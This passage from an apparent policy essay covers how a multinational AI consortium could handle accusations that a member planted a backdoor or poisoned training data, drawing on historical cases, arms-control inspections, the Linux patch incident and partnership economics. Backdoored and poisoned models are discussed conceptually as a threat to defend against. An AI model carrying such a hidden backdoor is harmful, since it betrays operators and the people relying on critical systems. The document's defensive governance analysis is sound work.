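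Moscow freed both prisoners on 1 July, the two embargoes ended, and the governments resumed talks on a trade agreement. According to Hansard (1933), the record of Parliament's debates, the minister Anthony Eden told the Commons that the embargo had achieved its purpose. When a member asked whether Moscow had admitted imprisoning the men wrongly, Eden avoided the question.

Moscow's motive is still uncertain, and it may have had more than one. Britain had given notice in October 1932 that it would end the existing trade agreement, so the prisoners may have been meant as bargaining chips. Thornton wrote that he had heard this from four sources before his arrest, but his account is hearsay. The Western Mail (1933) thought the police had barely considered the economic consequences, which would count against a bargaining plan. The Foreign Office told the Soviet ambassador that the charges were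 part of a "hunt for scapegoats" for industrial failures, as another report in Papers Past shows. The trial also gave prosecutors practice for the purge trials of 1936 to 1938.

The spying charge is harder to dismiss than the wrecking charge. A summary of Morrell's *Britain Confronts the Stalin Revolution* mentions the "apparent role" of Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre in the affair but does not describe that role.

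Britain had also made up its mind early. The Daily Telegraph, as Vessey notes, defended the engineers' integrity before the facts came out, and the government publicly declared the men innocent. It also edited the diplomatic telegrams it published to make its conduct look more judicious. Having both taken public positions, the two governments ended the affair with a deal, and nobody independent ever examined why the power stations had broken down.

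### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip it sold in China. The United States had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The summons was a public sign of distrust, although according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

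The regulator had some reason to worry about American intentions. In May, Congressman Bill Foster had proposed making Nvidia build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act the same month. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carries a report that the bill would require tracking technology and leave room for remote kill switches later.

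In a statement translated by TRT World, the regulator cited the American calls for tracking and said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. But Nvidia could know how to build a tracker without having put one in the H20, and the regulator does not appear to have published any test of the chip.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argued against the American proposals, saying a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. Its argument against kill switches is reasonable, but Chinese buyers could not use it to check what was inside the H20.

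In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. In December the United States agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, but Nvidia had sold none to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Washington later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, though Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had still delivered none. On 22 May, Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported that the company was still unsure whether it would sell any there.

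China's motive is no clearer than Moscow's was. The stronger warning about government work fits a real fear of backdoors, but China was also supporting its own chipmakers and pressing Chinese AI companies to buy from them, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Resentment may also have played a part. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* cites a report that senior Chinese leaders found this insulting.

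Many Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed procurement notices and other documents and found more than $3 billion of planned or completed Chinese computing projects tied to restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. Their choices are weak evidence of what security officials in Beijing believed.

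A consortium often cannot tell why one member is accusing another, but it can make sure that the accuser gains nothing from an accusation except an examination of the product.

### Inspection at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW oversees, has a procedure for handling accusations called a challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors visit any place in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse.

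The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council. It must say where it wants the inspectors to go and give the information behind its concern. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote against it. The nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, does the opposite and requires 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection before it can start.

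The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their arrival it must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site, but it has up to 108 hours to let the inspectors in. They then have 84 hours to work, unless the accused state agrees to more.

The inspectors work under rules called managed access. The host may remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to substances relevant to the treaty. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is inside.

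The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. They report what they found and how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

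No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. States rarely explain why, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but some risks are clear. The accuser has to hand over intelligence, and the suspect has almost five days to remove any evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the suspect can claim innocence and may demand an inspection in return.

Members also have gentler options. In 2021, 45 states used another part of the same article to send Russia written questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own. Each year without a challenge inspection has probably made a first request look more hostile, and so harder to make.

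A consortium could reduce this problem by inspecting every member regularly, so that an inspection is not an insult. It would also need to preserve evidence faster, because B could delete a log in a second, while a chemical plant is hard to clean in five days. A neutral body should therefore hold the daily checksums before anyone makes an accusation.

### What a penalty for false claims does

A penalty for being wrong might deter C from making a malicious accusation, but it might also keep C quiet about real tampering. In the earlier example, members accused 60 per cent of guilty partners and 30 per cent of innocent ones. Suppose a penalty cuts those rates to 40 and 5 per cent (all these numbers are invented).

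| Of 1,000 projects, 50 of them tampered with | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean projects with an accusation | 285 | about 48 |
| Tampered projects with no accusation | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of tampering after an accusation | 9.5% | 30% |
| Probability of tampering if nobody accuses | 2.9% | 3.2% |

With the penalty, an accusation is much stronger evidence of tampering, and about 237 more sound projects avoid one. But ten more cases of tampering go unreported. If A leaves whenever C makes an accusation, A gains 8 from each sound project saved and loses 202 from each missed case of tampering. A therefore gains about 1,900 and loses 2,020, which leaves it slightly worse off.

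The penalty looks even worse if the consortium responds to accusations sensibly. Suppose an accusation only leads the consortium to quarantine a batch of data, with a loss of 5 if the batch is clean. Preventing 237 false accusations then avoids a loss of about 1,200, but the ten missed cases still cause a loss of about 2,000. A consortium that handles accusations calmly can therefore tolerate many mistaken ones.

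These totals also leave out deterrence. A saboteur who knows that partners are afraid to speak up has more reason to try.

Penalizing every failed accusation would be especially unfair in disputes over AI models, because the available tests miss many backdoors. C could be right and still be penalized for failing to prove it. The consortium should punish an accuser only if the accuser knew the charge was false, for example because it had forged a log or hidden a test result that cleared B. If this rule halved false accusations without reducing true ones, it would save about 700 in the quarantine example, and no more tampering would be missed. Some honest members might still worry that a hostile panel would call a mistake a lie, so the consortium should have to prove the lie to the same high standard it uses for expulsion.

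### Hiding who reported

The people most likely to know about tampering work for the saboteur. Suppose an engineer at partner B sees a colleague poison a batch of data. If the consortium audits B only after a report, B will know that someone has talked as soon as the auditors arrive. Keeping the report confidential does not protect the engineer if only three people knew about the batch.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled how an authority should respond to reports it cannot verify when the wrongdoer can threaten the informant. They found that the authority should weaken the link between reports and its actions. It should sometimes act without a report, and may have to refrain from acting on some reports.

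Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its engineer will report the poisoned batch. If auditors come only after a report, B knows when they arrive that the engineer talked. If they also audit half of all unreported batches at random, they come for 55 batches in 100, and only 10 of those visits follow a report. B can then be only 18 per cent sure that the engineer talked.

Random audits also weaken B's threat. B could still threaten to punish the engineer whenever auditors appear, but an engineer who stayed silent would then have a 50 per cent chance of being punished anyway. The threat would therefore be less effective at keeping the engineer silent, and B would often punish loyal staff.

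Acting on only some reports would make the link between a report and the consortium's response even less clear. But the consortium would find it hard to justify ignoring a warning about a model that runs power grids, so it should rely on frequent random audits instead.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to this kind of protection. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh by phone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had complained. The estimated share reporting physical harassment almost quadrupled, from 1.5 per cent. But B's engineer would need more protection than a factory worker, because an intelligence service can tap phones and follow its staff. This could include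 a safe way to contact the auditors from outside B's territory.

The same method can protect a small member that is afraid to accuse a large one. It works better in a consortium of nine or more than in one of three, where members can easily guess who complained.

### A procedure for an AI consortium

The consortium could combine these ideas in the following timetable.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
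| Day 0 | The accuser files confidentially with a neutral body, naming the batch or checkpoint and describing the behaviour it saw |
| Day 1 | The neutral body quarantines the disputed work and tells members only that a review has begun |
| Day 3 | It draws five technical experts by lot from a list that every member has approved, leaving out nationals of the accuser and the suspect |
| Day 5 | The panel tells the suspect what the allegation is and which records it needs |
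| Day 19 | The suspect's reply is due |
| Day 60 | The panel reports what happened, what could have caused it and how sure it is |
| Day 75 | The adjudicators decide on any further measures |

Random reviews would begin with the same announcement as reviews prompted by an accusation, so the other members could not tell whether anyone had made one. The consortium should not copy the OPCW's vote on frivolous requests, because a vote would reveal the accusation to every government on the council. The neutral body could instead reject a filing that names no specific product or behaviour, and let the accuser correct it and file again.

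B's right to reply can conflict with an informant's safety, because the details of a charge may show who supplied them. The panel can often avoid this conflict by using the tip only to decide where to look, then asking B to answer the evidence it finds there. If the informant's testimony is the only evidence, the panel should not make a finding against B unless B can be told enough to answer it.

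The panel should be independent of all sides, unlike the engineers in the Moscow trial and Huawei's inspectors in Britain, who each depended on one. It should have its own staff, and members should pay for it in advance so that none of them can withhold money from a review it dislikes.

Until the panel reports, neither side may say in public who was responsible. The ban should not cover warnings about the fault. C must be free to tell other grid operators that the model can leave a login open, because they need to check their own systems. They can do that without knowing whether C suspects B.

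An accuser that lied should pay for the review and for the suspect's losses. The consortium should still let it make accusations, since otherwise a saboteur could tamper with the accuser's work more safely.

### If a government leaks anyway

Some governments will leak their accusations to the press even if they have signed a ban on making them publicly. An anonymous Russian official blamed an American astronaut for the hole in the Soyuz with no apparent consequences, and an AI consortium would find its leakers just as hard to identify. It should not punish a member on suspicion of leaking, because that would create another charge that an innocent member could not disprove. The consortium can enforce the ban only against public statements that ministers and officials make under their own names.

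But the procedure can make leaks less damaging. A member with good evidence can get a quarantine within a day by filing, so it has less need to go to the newspapers. Members that leak are then more likely to have weak evidence or another aim, so A should give an anonymous story less weight than it would without the procedure. This inference is only moderately strong, because a government with good evidence may also leak it to please voters or put pressure on the panel.

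The neutral body should respond to every press report by saying that it never confirms or denies an accusation. If it denied the false stories, its silence about the others would confirm them. B should be free to answer any public charge in public, even while the ban is in force. If the accusation has become widely known, the panel should publish its conclusion, with secrets removed, so that the leaker's version is not the only one people hear.

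The procedure is for members that want to raise a suspicion without destroying the project. It would not restrain a government that has decided to leave the consortium and wants to blame B for its departure.

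## What to do when a tampering dispute cannot be resolved

The panel may be unable to determine within its 60 days whether B planted the open login. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had a similar problem in 2021. They knew that researchers at one university had sent them deliberately flawed code, but not which of the university's several hundred earlier contributions they could trust.

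### How Linux developers re-examined a university's work

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota proposed flawed changes under two false names to find out whether the maintainers would notice. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board described the incident in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021).

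The researchers had sent five changes. One was a real fix sent from the wrong account. They meant another to be flawed but misunderstood the code, so it was harmless, and a maintainer accepted it. The other three were flawed, and none entered the kernel.

The board concluded that its review process had worked as intended. But LWN, a news site for Linux developers, noted that the maintainers did not always reject the changes because of the planted flaws, according to the extract in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Three attempts are also too few to tell how good the review is, because reviewers who miss 30% of flawed changes would still stop all three attempts about a third of the time.

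The ban came eight months later, over different changes. In April 2021 another Minnesota developer submitted poor code from an experimental bug-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought it was part of the same experiment. The developer denied this, but on 20 April Kroah-Hartman asked the other maintainers to reject everything from the university. Two days later the board said the new changes appeared to be honest mistakes. The ban stayed in place because the developers by then also doubted the university's older work.

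Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to refuse the university's changes unless the sender could prove they were valid, which reversed the burden of proof. The ban applied to university email addresses, although the flawed changes of 2020 had come from outside accounts.

The developers then went back through 435 accepted changes, some of them from before the research group existed.

| Result of the re-review | Changes |
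|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| In need of removal or repair | 39 |
| Faulty, but already repaired by others | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Withdrawn at the author's request | 1 |

Four-fifths of the changes were sound. Another 39 needed attention, including the harmless change from 2020, which the developers removed because it was submitted under a false name. The board did not link any other accepted change to the experiment. The developers had found dozens of faults but no successful sabotage, so a faulty change from Minnesota was poor evidence of bad intent.

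Three flawed changes, none of them accepted, led Kroah-Hartman to propose undoing 190 changes at once. That would have brought back many bugs that the university had correctly fixed, so other developers checked the changes by hand. More than 80 people helped with the review and repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University*. The work took about two weeks. In the final round, Kroah-Hartman (2021) removed seven changes and replaced 31 with correct versions.

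### Terms for return that did not settle the matter

The Linux Foundation asked the university to disclose every flawed change and withdraw the research paper, and the researchers did both within days. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reported that the foundation also wanted future experiments on people to have their consent. The board then recommended that the university find an experienced developer to check its changes before submission, and offered to help. The researchers apologised again and accepted the findings, and Cook (2021), a member of the board, thanked them for their earlier repairs.

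The dispute resumed in January 2022, when Minnesota researchers sent more changes that Kroah-Hartman considered incomplete or wrong. Kroah-Hartman (2022) wrote that incompetence can be hard to tell from malice, but "we are now going to have to treat this as malice". Kangjie Lu, who led the research group, had said that its members now checked one another's work and that he thought they had permission to resume. Kroah-Hartman denied giving permission. Another developer objected that refusing a valid repair would leave a bug in place. A third had forgotten about the ban and accepted a Minnesota change.

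Kroah-Hartman's complaint was reasonable, since careless work wastes reviewers' time whatever its author intends. But the group was now being treated like saboteurs for honest mistakes. The board's terms set no date for a decision and named nobody to judge whether the university had met them. The kernel community has since published its *Researcher Guidelines*, which forbid deliberately flawed submissions and require internal review from any group told that its work needs it.

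Linux developers could read and undo contributions one by one, but an AI consortium has no reliable way to remove the effects of B's batch of data from a finished model, because training on the batch may have altered every weight. The members have to go back to a copy saved before that training.

### Returning to a checkpoint everyone accepts

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and B's disputed batch enters it on day 60. The neutral body would freeze every checkpoint from then on, and the members would resume training from the day-60 checkpoint with other data. They would repeat five days of computing if C complains on day 65, or 40 days if nobody notices anything until the run ends.

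The members should sometimes start retraining before the panel reaches a verdict. If C complains on day 100 and the members retrain at once, they have a replacement model on day 140. If they first wait 75 days for the panel, which then fails to agree, the replacement arrives on day 215. Retraining at once wastes 40 days of computing if the panel clears B, but the members may prefer that to almost four months without a model.

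Returning late to an old checkpoint discards more work than quarantining a single batch, so it needs stronger evidence. In the earlier calculation, the loss from quarantining an innocent member's batch was 5, and the required probability of tampering was 2.4 per cent. If the loss from discarding 40 days of work is 20 (another invented figure), the required probability rises to about 9 per cent. Until the evidence reaches that level, the members can keep the finished model away from the power grids without retraining anything.

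The neutral body should keep the frozen checkpoints because they are evidence. Investigators of the Soyuz leak lost their evidence when the damaged module burned up. A better detector may also be available in a few years, and testing the checkpoints with it could clear B or reveal the backdoor.

Copies should be in at least three member states, so that no government can destroy the only one. The neutral body's checksums would reveal an altered copy. Each copy could also be stolen, but the members can reduce that risk by encrypting the copies and dividing the keys, as Forethought proposes for finished weights.

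Storage is cheap enough for the members to save checkpoints daily. At an assumed 12 bytes per weight, a checkpoint from which training can resume takes up 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Keeping a hundred daily checkpoints in each of three countries would take 3,600 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, that costs $72,000 a month, very little compared with the cost of training such a model. Saving only once every 20 days would reduce the storage bill but could cost more in repeated training. If B's batch arrived on day 59, the members would have to return to day 40 and repeat 19 days of training that nobody disputed.

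The schedule helps only if each member's data enters training separately. Developers usually mix data from many sources throughout training, so every checkpoint after the first day would have been trained partly on B's data. A consortium that wants to be able to return to a checkpoint from before a member's data was used must therefore train on contributions in separate blocks, which may produce a somewhat worse model. It could limit the loss in quality by mixing the public data as usual and saving the members' private data, where an insider can do the most harm, for separate blocks near the end.

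Retraining also provides some evidence about the cause. If a fault appears reliably in both the old model and a new one trained without B's batch, the batch probably didn't cause it. If the fault disappears, the batch is more likely to be the cause, though B may have collected the bad text innocently from the web. The members couldn't use C's open login for this test, because the old model made that mistake only once.

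### If no checkpoint is trusted

C may come to doubt the day-60 checkpoint as well, since a partner willing to poison one batch might have poisoned an earlier one. The Linux developers' doubts spread in the same way, from a few new changes to years of old ones. To keep doubt from spreading indefinitely, the consortium could ask an accuser to name the earliest checkpoint it distrusts, and then accept an earlier date only if there is new evidence.

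Members could also approve each checkpoint during training. Approval should affect only who pays for retraining. C should still be able to report a backdoor it discovers later and keep the model off its grid. If C approved the day-40 checkpoint and then rejects it without new evidence, C could pay for the extra 20 days. Otherwise the members should share the cost. Charging C for every return to an earlier checkpoint would discourage honest warnings, and charging B would punish it without a finding of tampering.

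If all the checkpoints are in doubt, the members can start again with data that every one of them has checked, which would take the full 100 days. They could save time by starting from an outside company's published weights, but they would have to trust that company and could not inspect its model any better than their own. They could also keep the disputed model for tasks where a backdoor would do little harm, such as drafting documents that people read before using. C's exit threshold would be much higher for a model that never touches its control code.

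Starting over is worthwhile only if the members can agree on what went wrong with the old arrangement. If C distrusts B itself, and not just certain data, C will distrust the new model as soon as B contributes to it.

### Leaving with a copy

Software developers who fall out over a shared program often fork it, meaning one group takes a copy and develops it separately. An AI consortium could give each member the right to do the same. This would make it harder for partners to coerce a member by threatening to cut it off. Without that right, a state that had closed its own laboratories to join would have to accept almost any demand they made.

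The same right makes leaving more attractive. If a copy raises C's outside option from 2 to 6, C's exit threshold halves, from 3.8 to 1.9 per cent. This could break up a project in which nobody has accused anyone. In the earlier example, A put the chance of tampering at 2.9 per cent when C stayed silent, and remained in the project. A would leave at that same level of suspicion if a copy raised its outside option to 6.

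That calculation assumes the copy is clean. If C takes the latest version, it takes any backdoor too, and it loses B's future work without becoming any safer. A fork protects C only if it starts from a checkpoint C trusts. B also has a right to a copy, so if B is the saboteur, it could damage the shared model and then leave with a good version from before the sabotage.

Forks also spread dangerous abilities. A frontier model may be able to help attackers find weaknesses in software, and a consortium of nine could end up with nine governments holding separate copies. Each government would decide how well to guard its copy and whether to remove the model's safety limits. Forethought's plan to divide the keys to the weights is meant largely to prevent any one state from making those decisions alone, and an unrestricted right to fork would remove that protection.

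A narrower right to fork would keep most of the benefit. Members could claim a fork if the project closed or if the others cut them off without the required vote, but not just because they wanted to leave. C's outside option would then stay near 2 in normal times. For the most dangerous models, a departing member could receive a guaranteed share of computing time on servers in a neutral country instead of the weights. The member would still depend on the neutral country to keep the servers running, but that is better than depending on the partners it has just quarrelled with.

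### Buying a partner out

Business partners who can no longer work together usually try to buy each other out. Economists have studied which rules let them do this without a court valuing the business.

In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) considered partners who each know privately how much they value a shared asset, with valuations that are independent of one another. They looked for a procedure that gives the asset to the partner who values it most and lets every partner expect to do at least as well as by keeping its share. They proved that such a procedure always exists if the shares are equal, and that none exists if one partner owns everything.

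Between these extremes, the result depends on how the valuations are spread. If every value between a minimum of zero and some maximum is equally likely, *n* partners can dissolve efficiently when

the sum of each share raised to the power *n* / (*n* − 1) is at most *n* / (*n* + 1).

For three equal partners the sum is 0.58, well under the limit of 0.75. If one partner owns 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the sum is 0.78, and no procedure will work, because the large owner has far more to sell than to buy and so gains by overstating its valuation. A partner that is as likely to buy as to sell has no reason to misstate. Having more members helps, so a consortium of nine in which one state held 52 per cent and the rest 6 per cent each would pass, with a sum of 0.82 against a limit of 0.9.

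The procedure is a sealed auction in which the highest bidder gets the asset and every partner pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids. If three equal partners bid 12, 6 and 3, the winner pays 7.5, the second receives 1.5 and the third receives 6. Partners with unequal shares also make fixed payments beforehand to compensate the larger owners.

Real contracts between two partners often use a simpler rule called the Texas shootout. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy or sell at it. The partner who names the price has a reason to be fair, like a child who cuts a cake and lets another choose the slice. But Cramton and colleagues showed that the asset can still go to the partner who values it less. Suppose C thinks the whole project is worth 10 but names a price based on 8, hoping to buy cheaply. If B thinks it is worth 9, B will buy, even though C values it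 more.

Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2010), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy*, asked why partners rarely use these clauses even though many contracts contain them. In their model, the business is worth the same to both partners, but one knows more about its value. The owners avoid naming a price at which they might have to buy or sell, make ordinary one-way offers instead, and sometimes fail to agree. The clause may still be useful if nobody invokes it. Bauch and Riedel (2022), in *The Texas Shoot Out under Knightian Uncertainty*, suggest that it can prevent a premature break-up because partners who cannot put probabilities on the outcome are wary of invoking it.

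A tampering dispute is close to the worst case for a buy-out because B knows whether it planted a backdoor and C does not. If C names a price, a guilty B will gladly sell, and C will have paid its saboteur for a model that still contains the backdoor. An innocent B might sell at the same price, so C could not infer from the sale whether B was guilty. The auction has the same weakness because it relies on independent valuations, and here they all depend on whether the model has been tampered with.

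Selling a share in an AI model also doesn't guarantee that the seller gives up the model. B could promise to delete its copy but secretly keep one, and no one could prove that it had. Cramton and colleagues also assume that every partner can afford to pay, but the richest state in a consortium could name a price that a small one could never match.

Buildings, chips and electricity contracts are much easier to divide this way. Only one owner can use a data centre at full capacity, and inspectors can check that the seller has left. The consortium could auction the hardware under the Cramton rule and settle separately who, if anyone, keeps the weights.

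### Small penalties first

Most disputes should not come close to ending the project. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation canals, where each user is tempted to take too much. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares arrangements that lasted for generations with others that failed. In the lasting ones, users watched one another or hired guards who answered to them. A first offence usually brought a small penalty, and more serious or repeated offences brought larger ones.

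Ostrom argues that such small fines can work even when someone could gain more by cheating, because most people will keep a rule as long as they believe that most others do. A small fine is enough to show the offender that someone noticed and to reassure everyone else that the guards are watching. A large fine on someone who broke a rule in an emergency may only cause resentment.

A consortium can copy this graduated response, a series of measures agreed beforehand, for breaches that everyone can see, such as a missing log or a late delivery. Sabotage such as a backdoor or poisoned data is different because C cannot see B doing it, whereas a farmer waiting for water can see a neighbour taking it out of turn. A first offence could black out a city. Members of Ostrom's communities would also go on living beside one another whatever happened. The measures should therefore begin with precautions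 that protect the product and imply no guilt, and move to penalties only when there is evidence against a member.

| Step | Measure | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The disputed batch goes into quarantine, and auditors check every member's next batch more closely | The panel clears the batch or the members vote to release it |
| 2 | Neutral engineers observe the suspect's stage of the training | After six months with complete logs |
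| 3 | Another member takes over that stage, and the suspect keeps its vote and its use of the model | After a year, unless there is new evidence |
| 4 | The suspect loses its vote on training decisions | After two years, unless the members renew the measure |
| 5 | The consortium expels the suspect and pays for its share of the hardware | If the members readmit it |

The first two steps require only a specific reason for concern, while the later ones require the stronger proof already described. The consortium can skip steps if the evidence justifies it. If investigators find a signed order to plant a backdoor, for example, it would make no sense to start with observers.

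The last column matters as much as the others because a suspect that knows how a measure will end has a reason to cooperate with it. If B expects to be under suspicion forever, it may as well leave. Minnesota's researchers apologised, withdrew their paper and disclosed what they had done, but nine months later they still disagreed with Kroah-Hartman about whether they could contribute.

A patient saboteur can wait for precautions with fixed end dates to expire. This is a good reason to keep precautions permanently in place for everyone on the most dangerous work, such as the rule that two members approve every change.

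### When the panel cannot decide

Even a good escalation ladder does not settle what happens if the panel cannot tell whether tampering occurred and the members cannot agree on the next step. Whoever benefits from the lack of agreement then has no reason to compromise. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed this problem with a rule known as snapback.

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work, and the other parties (China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union) agreed to relief from sanctions. The Western governments feared that Iran would break the deal and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions in the UN Security Council. Security Council resolution 2231 therefore made the Council vote on whether to continue the relief instead of whether to restore the sanctions, so a veto would bring the UN sanctions back.

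A party with a complaint first took it to a joint commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could take another 15 days, an advisory board of three could give an opinion, and the commission then had five days to consider that opinion. If the complaint was still unresolved, the party could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions then came back unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

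Sanctions relief could continue only if the UN Security Council passed a resolution to keep it, which required at least nine of 15 votes and no veto. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium and returned to talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

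Nine members voted against keeping the sanctions relief. Nine votes are normally enough to pass a resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed one imposing new sanctions. They could not veto snapback, because the sanctions returned by default unless the Council voted to keep the relief.

Even so, Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had legally returned, partly because they thought the three European states had not followed the earlier steps properly. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States had also tried to use snapback, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt. An automatic rule still depends on the members agreeing who may start it and whether they have done so correctly.

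The European states' right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so they had to act before then or lose it. This deadline put pressure on Iran to make an offer but left little time to negotiate. A consortium should avoid an expiry date that forces a member to either make its accusation now or give it up forever.

Snapback also suits a consortium less well because its members may have no way to test a suspicion of tampering. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, and the argument was mainly about how to respond. If any member could restore penalties against B based on an untestable suspicion, C or one of C's allies could remove B whenever it liked.

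When a tampering dispute cannot be resolved, a consortium can keep precautions in place by default and let penalties lapse by default. Suppose a consortium has nine members, and member C accuses member B of tampering with a batch of data. Neither may vote on the dispute. The batch would stay in quarantine unless five of the other seven members voted to release it, and any penalty on B would lapse unless five of them voted to keep it. If the panel hearing the dispute could not decide and the members were split, B would remain in the consortium, but its data would stay excluded.

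C could still abuse the rule by challenging one batch after another, since each deadlock would keep more of B's work out of the model. After a second deadlock, the members could ask another state to collect the same kind of data, with C paying part of the cost. C's share should be small, because the charge would deter some honest complaints.

The members could also keep two versions of the model, one trained with B's batch and one retrained without it from the day-60 checkpoint, and let each state choose which to run. Suppose C gains 7 from the version without the batch, instead of 10, and puts the remaining chance of tampering at 1 per cent. Staying would be worth about 4.9 to C, compared with 2 for going alone. The members would have to pay for 40 more days of computing and maintain both versions, and the arrangement would work only while C still trusted the day-60 checkpoint.
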